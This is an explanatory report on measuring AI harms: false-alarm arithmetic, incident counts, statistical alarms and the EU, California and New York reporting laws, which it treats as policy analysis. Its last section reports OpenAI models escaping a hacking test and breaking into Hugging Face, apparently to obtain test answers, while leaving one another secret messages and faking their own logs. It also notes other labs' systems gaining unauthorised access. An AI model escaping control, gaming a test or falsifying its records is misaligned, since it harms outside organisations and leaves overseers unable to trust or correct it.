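### A million false alarms

Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's billion users are planning violence. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 planners and about a million other people, so only about 1 flag in 1,100 is correct.

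In general, if a share p of users are dangerous, and the classifier catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, this is roughly sp/f. Catching all 1,000 planners would only raise the chance that a flag is right from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 1,000. For half the flags to be right, the classifier would have to raise fewer than one false alarm per million users.

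A second stage of review helps much more. Suppose trained reviewers read every flagged conversation, recognise 90% of the planners and wrongly pass on 1% of the others. That leaves 810 planners and about 10,000 other people, so about 1 in 13 of those still flagged is a planner. A third check with the same accuracy would leave 729 planners and 100 others, but the three checks together would have missed 271 of the original 1,000 planners. At five minutes per conversation, the first round of reading alone takes about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 people working full time for a year.

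Extra stages help this much only if they make different mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags a crime novelist's draft chapter, a reviewer who sees only that chapter may make the same mistake. Later checks should therefore use new information, such as the user's other conversations.

How sure a company needs to be depends on what it will do next. A 1 in 1,100 chance is enough to justify showing someone a crisis line number, which does almost no harm if they don't need it, but it is far too low to justify giving a million names to the police.

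False alarms also make it hard to follow a trend. If the number of planners doubled, the classifier would flag 900 more people on top of the existing million, a rise of less than 0.1%. If its false-alarm rate rose from 0.100% to 0.101%, it would flag 10,000 more. A developer that tracked only the number of flags would miss the doubling and might mistake the change in the false-alarm rate for a real rise in harm.

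### Why raw counts mislead

Counts of reported incidents have a similar weakness because they depend on how much people use a system and how readily they report harm. The count would triple with no change in total harm if use doubled, harm per use halved, and people became three times as likely to report each harm. New laws can also change the count. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or vague reporting duties can overwhelm a reporting system with low-quality reports.

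*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well news-based counts follow official ones by comparing driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that companies must file in California. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant match. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision in every month. News coverage is a poor guide to how often driverless cars crash, probably because many collisions are too minor to make the news.

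Abraham and colleagues correct the database's counts for late reports, the amount of use and media attention, which they measure through Google searches. Driverless-car incidents took an average of 170 days to appear as reports, so the most recent months tend to look safer than they were. For deepfakes, the corrected series rose in March 2022, about a year before the surge in the raw count. But nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so the researchers made a rough estimate of use from the popularity of deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They sensibly want experts to judge from the results whether a danger has grown, instead of leaving that to a formula.

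### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues offer a simpler method, which compares two periods in four steps:

1. Write a precise monitoring question. It names the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe.
2. Estimate the total harm and the exposure separately for each period.
3. Grade the evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement, such as official crash filings. Tier 2 combines partial sources, and tier 3 relies on experts to suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate, which is tier 4. The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result.
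4. Work out whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling, and classify the result.

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating: protect those still at risk | Receding: continue as before |

If either trend is too flat or too uncertain, the result is "unclassifiable". Comparing two periods cancels out steady errors. If a database records one case in 50 in both years, its totals are far too low but its trend is right. The trend is wrong if reporting habits change between the two years, for example because a famous lawsuit makes people look for similar cases.

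The method works best where companies have to report. US driverless-car crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, so the trend is mitigating. The trend in deepfake investment scams is unclassifiable, largely because nobody records failed attempts.

### Chatbots and self-harm

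Mengesha and colleagues also applied the method to US conversations in which people seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations each year involve a chatbot that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

Nobody had counted these conversations, so the researchers built a tier 2 estimate. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the roughly 18% who are in the US, and scaled up to cover other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. They then applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They took the share of bad answers from OpenAI's tests of successive models, using about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

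| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per conversation fell by almost half, while the number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million. The trend counts as "mitigating" because the rate fell, but that label doesn't measure how large the problem is.

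To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm figure was probably within a factor of 2 of the truth, and each exposure figure within a factor of 1.5. Their classifier gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. The method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt, so these weights are not ordinary probabilities. Without that adjustment, the same inputs give about an 82% chance of mitigating and a 14% chance of escalating.

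Whether the result is right depends mainly on three assumptions:

- *The 0.15% share never changed.* OpenAI published this figure in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to both years. If the share in 2024 was really 0.30%, there were 4.8 million harmful conversations that year, and total harm fell instead of growing. The harmful share would still be 60%, because the error affects harm and exposure equally.
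- *OpenAI's test results hold in real use.* The whole fall in the harmful share comes from tests of newer models on difficult conversations. Ordinary conversations may be easier, which would make both harm totals too high. The improvement may also be smaller in very long chats, or among users who chose an older model. If real answers did not improve at all, harmful conversations tripled to 7.2 million.
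- *Other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.* This assumption is less likely to overturn the result. If a third of the 2025 conversations took place on chatbots that had not improved, the overall harmful share would be about 42%, still well below 60%.

The estimate also averages over all users, and that average could improve while teenagers' risk gets worse. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers.

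### Complaints that are unusually common

Drug-safety specialists often know how many people have reported a side effect but not how many have taken the drug. They therefore compare reports with other reports. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports of a particular harm from one product, and b is the number of all other reports about that product. The corresponding counts for other products are c and d.

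Suppose the pharmacy receives 500 complaints about its chatbot, and 40 of them (8%) mention a wrong dose, compared with 400 of 20,000 complaints (2%) about similar chatbots. The first percentage is four times the second, which is a good reason to investigate. But this ratio also depends on what else people complain about, so it does not mean that the chatbot is four times as dangerous. If the pharmacy received another 1,500 complaints about an outage, the share mentioning a wrong dose would fall to 2% and the ratio to 1, even though just as many customers would have received a wrong dose.

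*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) uses a related ratio to find groups that a system harms more than others. The ratio is a group's share of reports divided by its share of all users. If parents who enter weights in pounds make up 10% of the chatbot's users but 35% of complaints, their ratio is 3.5.

Those parents might complain more readily. If they file at most b times as many reports per harm as users in general, their true risk, relative to the average, is at least the ratio divided by b. With b = 1.4, their risk is at least 2.5 times the average. Readiness to complain would explain the whole difference only if they filed 3.5 times as many reports per harm as users in general.

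The researchers tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group with more than twice its expected share of reports. Their main test would have flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected. But the researchers already knew which illness to look for. A regulator that searched thousands of possible side effects would need stronger evidence for each one or get more false alarms.

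They also simulated complaints from people who had been refused mortgages. When they looked for groups with at least 1.2 times their expected share of complaints, the same test needed 403 to 638 reports on average, depending on who complained. At 1.8 times, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400, but the groups it found were more severely affected. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low ratio and raising it as reports come in, which their method allows without extra false alarms.

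A high ratio can also reflect strong feelings. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined posts made on a Reddit forum in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5. At least 30.5% of the complaints about the new model involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT, although an earlier usage study had found that under 2% of messages were about companionship or emotional topics. The change may have hurt these users more than others, but people who have lost something they loved are also more likely to post about it.

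### Alarms for repeated checks

A company that monitors continuously is likely to get false alarms because it tests so often. Suppose the pharmacy tests every week whether its error rate has risen, using the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm. If the underlying rate doesn't change and the weeks are independent, the pharmacy has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²).

A control chart makes such alarms rarer by raising the bar. If the normal error rate is p₀ and the company checks n answers a week, the alarm goes off when the observed rate exceeds

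p₀ + k√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation, the usual size of random variation. The company chooses k. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers contain a small error, such as a missing warning, and the pharmacy checks 10,000 answers a week. It expects 100 errors, with a standard deviation of about 10. With k = 2, the alarm goes off above 120 errors, and the pharmacy gets about one false alarm a year. With k = 3, the limit is 130, and it gets fewer than one a decade.

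A small rise takes longer to detect with the stricter limit. If the error rate rises to 1.1%, a typical week has 110 errors. The alarm at 120 would take about six weeks to go off, and the alarm at 130 about nine months. A modest rise can stay below such a limit for years. After March 2022, the deepfake series of Abraham and colleagues stayed above its historical average for 43 months, by 0.43 standard deviations, and no month reached their limit of 2.

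The pharmacy can catch small rises sooner by adding up the weekly excess in a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's errors − 105)

In normal weeks the total keeps falling back towards zero. At 110 errors a week, the total grows by about 5 each week, so an alarm set at 50 goes off after about ten weeks. False alarms are about as rare as with the limit of 130.

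Any of these charts will eventually produce a false alarm if it runs for long enough. "Anytime-valid" tests limit the chance that this ever happens, however often someone looks. One version works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the error rate is above p₀. After each answer,

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(x − p₀))

where x is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and λ is the size of the bet. If the rate is really p₀ or lower, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

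With p₀ = 1% and λ = 1, each right answer reduces the stake by 1% and each wrong one almost doubles it. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, the pharmacy sets the alarm to go off when the stake reaches 20. If 6 of the first 100 answers are wrong, the stake reaches 24 and the alarm goes off. If only one is wrong, the stake falls to 0.74. The vaccine study used a test of this kind and raised the alarm threshold 29-fold because it was following 29 groups.

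The guarantee usually makes detection somewhat slower. In the vaccine data, an approximate test without the full guarantee flagged the same group a month earlier, after 34 reports. When people are getting hurt, a company may reasonably prefer the faster test and accept more false alarms, as long as its first response is only to investigate.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues applied anytime-valid tests to three years of posts on a Reddit forum. The tests could have detected a rise in posts about emotional attachment and support by October 2024, six months before the flattering GPT-4o update. Forum members are not typical users, so the result does not show how many people were affected. But detecting the rise then could have given OpenAI a reason to check its own logs, which cover typical users.

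### Checking the alarm itself

An alarm can also go off because the tool that measures errors has changed. Many companies use one model to grade another's answers, and the grader's supplier may update it without telling them. A fall in scores could then come from either a worse product or a stricter grader.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests a way to tell whether a product or its grader has changed. People mark a fixed set of answers in advance, and the current grader regularly marks some of them again. The product cannot change these old answers, so if their marks shift, the grader must have changed. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product.

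On the same task, a conventional test repeated after every new mark raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. A Page–Hinkley detector, which is related to the cumulative sum, kept false alarms within its limit but detected one real change in the grader only 8% of the time.

For the pharmacy, the fixed set could be 200 dosing answers that pharmacists have already marked. It would need new examples from time to time, because a checker can go wrong on a new medicine while still marking all the old answers correctly.

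Even an alarm with a mathematical guarantee can fail if its assumptions don't fit the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that one family of anytime-valid detectors went off in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. An alarm that always goes off can't distinguish good periods from bad ones. A chatbot's errors could cause similar trouble if they arrive in clusters. For example, a flu outbreak might bring thousands of questions about the same medicine in one week, and the error rate would jump even though the chatbot had not changed.

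The paper recommends counting how often an alarm goes off on clean data before relying on it. The pharmacy could run its alarm on three months of answers that pharmacists had already checked. In the forecasting study, the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage, so the pharmacy should also start with a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. For example, a pharmacist could check the next 50 answers by hand before anyone switches off the chatbot.

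## What the law requires to be reported, and when

Once a company accepts that an alarm is real, the law may give it only days to tell an authority. According to Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's 2023 rule requires companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. California passed a reporting law in September 2025, and New York's takes effect in 2027.

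| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | Provider | Death or other serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority or the EU's AI Office | Nothing automatically | National penalties, or €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office enforces |
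| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (now) | Developer | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office | Nothing automatically | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 (now) | Developer of a frontier model | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | A yearly anonymised summary | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
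| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developer | California's definition | 72 hours | State financial regulator | A yearly report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's main reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education and policing, and some that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 72, the provider must monitor such a system for as long as it is in use and collect performance data from deployers and other sources. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation.

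The European Commission was going to impose a standard template for these plans. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, replaced the mandatory template with guidance and a voluntary one, so that providers can fit the monitoring to their own organisation. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

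Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the reporting rule, gives the deadlines. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member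 states. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

A provider therefore cannot wait for proof that its system caused the harm before reporting it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance also treats an indirect link as enough, such as when a doctor relies on a system's mistaken analysis and the patient is harmed as a result.

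After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. OpenAI changed the flattering version of GPT-4o on the Sunday night after its release. A provider of a high-risk system could act just as fast, but it would have to notify the authority first and would be wise to keep a copy of the faulty version. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

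### When the EU duty starts

The online copy of Article 73 gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The July amendments did not change that date, because they postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which do not include Article 73. But those sections contain the test for deciding which systems are high-risk, and until the test applies, Article 73 does not bind any provider. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore dates the reporting duty from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

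Even then, the duty will not apply to most older systems. If a company starts selling a job application screening program in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the Act's high-risk rules will not cover it. An identical program launched in January 2028 would have to comply from its first day. Older systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers must comply by August 2030.

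The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026. The delay does little damage while nobody has to report, but providers need to know before December 2027 how the Commission will decide when a company has "become aware" of an incident, because the reporting deadline is counted from then.

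The July amendments also changed who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that if the same company makes both the general-purpose model and the product built on it, the report will go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI. There are exceptions, including for regulated products. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep its data, and fine it for breaking any applicable rule, including the duty to report. It can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to cooperate. It must publish its decisions on fines with the companies' names, so the public could learn that a company failed to report even if it never saw the reports other companies filed on time.

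The child's liver damage in the pharmacy example would probably not have to be reported under Article 73. If the chatbot counts as a medical device, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. It leaves injuries to medical-device law, which has its own reporting rules. If the chatbot is not a medical device, it is unlikely to be high-risk, because advice on doses is not one of the listed sensitive uses.

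### The most capable general-purpose models

One EU reporting duty does apply today, to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 has bound these developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

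"Without undue delay" gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, supplies one for each kind of harm:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

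The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines count from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. A company that has not signed must still report, but it can argue about how much delay is "undue".

The Commission began to use these rules in earnest in the autumn of 2026 (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report one of them, the intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

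### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
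2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that put 60 children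 in hospital by giving wrong doses would exceed the 50-person threshold but would probably have done none of these things. The 50-person and $1 billion thresholds do not apply to stolen weights or loss of control, where one injured person is enough to require a report.

The law counts damage to both tangible and intangible property, but not a fall in the value of a company's shares. Summaries differ on whether property damage counts, and some of the confusion may come from earlier drafts. The California State Assembly analysed one version that set a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and would have required developers to report to the Attorney General instead of the Office of Emergency Services.

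Another California State Assembly analysis records that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". If thieves copy a model's weights and hurt nobody, the developer does not have to report the theft to California, but would have five days to report it under the EU's Code. The EU approach is better here, because nobody can recall the stolen copies and an early report gives the authority time to prepare before anyone is injured.

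The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unlike Article 73, the statute does not require a developer to report an incident when a causal link to its model is only reasonably likely. A company that is unsure whether its model caused an injury therefore has more freedom to keep investigating in private.

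Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Only these developers face a penalty for failing to report, of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU's 3% penalty would be $300 million.

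The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must each year produce an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, according to the statute's text in the legal database Counsel Stack. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If only two or three developers have reported anything, removing whatever could identify them may leave very little information.

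### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had its own definition, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopted California's definition. Developers therefore don't have to classify each event twice, but the deadlines still differ. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office announced that companies would have to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that they had occurred.

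Illinois also has a law, and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares all three states in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026).

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer learns that one of its agents has escaped its control and that a patient has died as a result. If other people are still in danger, it must alert a suitable authority in California by 2 March. Its report to New York is due by 4 March, its report to the EU's AI Office by 11 March if it has signed the Code, and its report to California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. The simplest course is to write one report by the shortest deadline, send it to every recipient and correct it later. California and the EU both allow later additions.

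No general federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. Senator Mark Warner proposed one that would have given developers 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security, but opponents blocked the proposal on 29 September 2026. In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would combine reports of serious safety incidents with independent audits. RadarFirst, a company that sells incident-management software, expects Congress to keep debating the bill's deadlines, definitions and effect on state law.

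California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Warner's 30-day deadline, twice as long as California's 15 days, might not have qualified.

### Seven choices in a reporting system

These laws differ on the same few questions. Wei and Heim identify seven of them, drawing on US reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table applies their list to the EU's rule for high-risk systems and to California's law.

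| Choice | Options | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or accountability | Both | Both |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments | Providers to an authority | Developers and the public to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and rights | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss, harm | Harm | Mostly harm, plus some deception by models |
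| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory for frontier models, voluntary for others |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Known to the authority | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Investigation, correction and regulatory action | Review, possible sharing, yearly summary |

The first choice, whether a reporting system is for learning or accountability, affects most of the others. Learning depends on people admitting mistakes freely, while a system for accountability uses what they admit to order corrections or impose penalties. A pilot who expects a fine for reporting an error will probably keep quiet about it. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare, and suggest that a government that wants both may need two separate systems.

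American aviation shows how confidential reporting can work. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which go to investigators.

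AI has no equivalent. The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps a little, but it doesn't rule out a fine from the AI Office. California's confidentiality rules protect a company's reputation better than they protect the company from the state, because the Attorney General can see the reports, pass them on and sue for penalties. That risk of penalties is reasonable when someone has died, but it gives a company's lawyers good reason to advise against reporting a near miss that the company could have kept to itself.

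### Mandatory and voluntary reports

Gailmard and colleagues also recommend making reporting mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and relying on voluntary reports for lesser harms, at least at first. This would lower companies' costs and give them time to learn to trust the system.

A mandatory rule can make companies report cases they would prefer to hide, but they tend to report only what the rule's definition covers. Voluntary reports can reveal problems that no legislator thought to define, provided people have a reason to send them. California "encourages" developers to report incidents with less advanced models but offers them nothing in return, so it will probably receive few reports.

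People can also see the same incident differently, so there is a case for collecting reports from several groups. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US, which estimated that 91% reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. In an emergency-room study, healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers found some that the staff had not reported.

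The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. The US drug regulator instead has one main system, MedWatch, with different forms for different people. A single system with several forms seems the better way to start for AI, because a parent or a nurse may not know whether a fault lies with the model, the product built on it or the way someone used it.

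California lets members of the public report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the state has to ask on the reporting form why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The father in the pharmacy example could describe his daughter's illness and the chatbot's answer, but he could hardly explain how they fit a definition built around weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The state would also not have to review his report, though it must review those from developers.

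### What the recipient does next

Gailmard and colleagues list six things that a reporting system's designers must specify: which events to report, what information to include and how to submit it, who must report, when, who receives and uses the information, and what penalties and protections apply. Legislators have specified the timeline in much more detail than the use of the information. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report, but the statute sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the office to respond. The EU's seven-day limit for authorities is much stronger, though it will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply.

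Responding to reports also takes staff. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Anthropic received a $4 billion investment from Amazon. An authority with a small staff of experts could investigate a few serious reports well, but not thousands of minor ones.

Warning other businesses that use the same faulty model takes fewer resources than an investigation and may prevent more harm. California's law allows officials to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't set up a way to warn those businesses. If officials review an incident just after finishing a yearly summary, the public may have to wait almost a year to read about it in the next one, which won't name the company or the model.

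## Incidents the reporting triggers miss

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. California's SB 53 covers both cyberattacks by AI and loss of control, yet OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

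### Why the intrusion did not count

Snow's conclusion follows easily from three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but nobody appears to have been physically harmed. The clause on catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but the known damage was far below its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

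The case for applying the fourth clause is stronger, because it covers deception of the developer and does not require an injury. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on the intrusion. They found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts deception of the developer from reporting only if it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the whole episode as exempt because it began in a safety test, but that test measured hacking. There is therefore a reasonable argument that the faked logs were reportable. OpenAI could reply that they did not show a "materially increased catastrophic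 risk", which the clause also requires, and the law doesn't explain how to measure such an increase.

The public learned of the intrusion because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to one of OpenAI's own tests, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged its part a few days later and said it had also been in touch with law enforcement. If the models had attacked a company with weaker security, the public might have depended entirely on OpenAI to disclose the attack.

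OpenAI then let METR and Redwood investigate only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked, which a regulator would probably have examined first.

All this happened inside OpenAI, and at least one of the models was not yet on sale, so no user could have complained about it. SB 53 covers some failures of this kind, because its definition of an incident doesn't depend on release and the state's reporting form includes a question about whether the model was in internal use. This case fell short of the amount of harm the law requires. Other duties begin at release. For example, a developer has to publish its transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, and the EU's Article 73 is designed around systems in use. Such rules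 made sense when an unreleased model could hurt nobody outside the company. But a model that can act on the internet can harm outsiders during a test, so the duty to report should begin with the first such test.

### Proposals to change SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

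That wording would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and the word "could" means nobody would have to wait for proof of harm. It would not cover a model that deceives only its developer, and it probably would not cover the other OpenAI model that escaped its restrictions that month and posted its work on a public website. OpenAI also asked for a duty to monitor, but that would do little for outsiders unless the law also required developers to report what they found.

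The proposal might help OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed in the article, points out that smaller competitors may not be able to afford such costs. This is a fair objection to expensive security rules but a weak one to reporting, because telling the state that a model has broken into another company costs little.

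Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong. By September he was arguing that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Nobody can test Wiener's claim now, but auditors with a legal right of access could at least have asked the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to pursue.

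The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible, because some incidents, such as the theft of payroll data, reveal nothing about a company's models. In this case, however, the models did the hacking. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not require the companies to report these incidents either.

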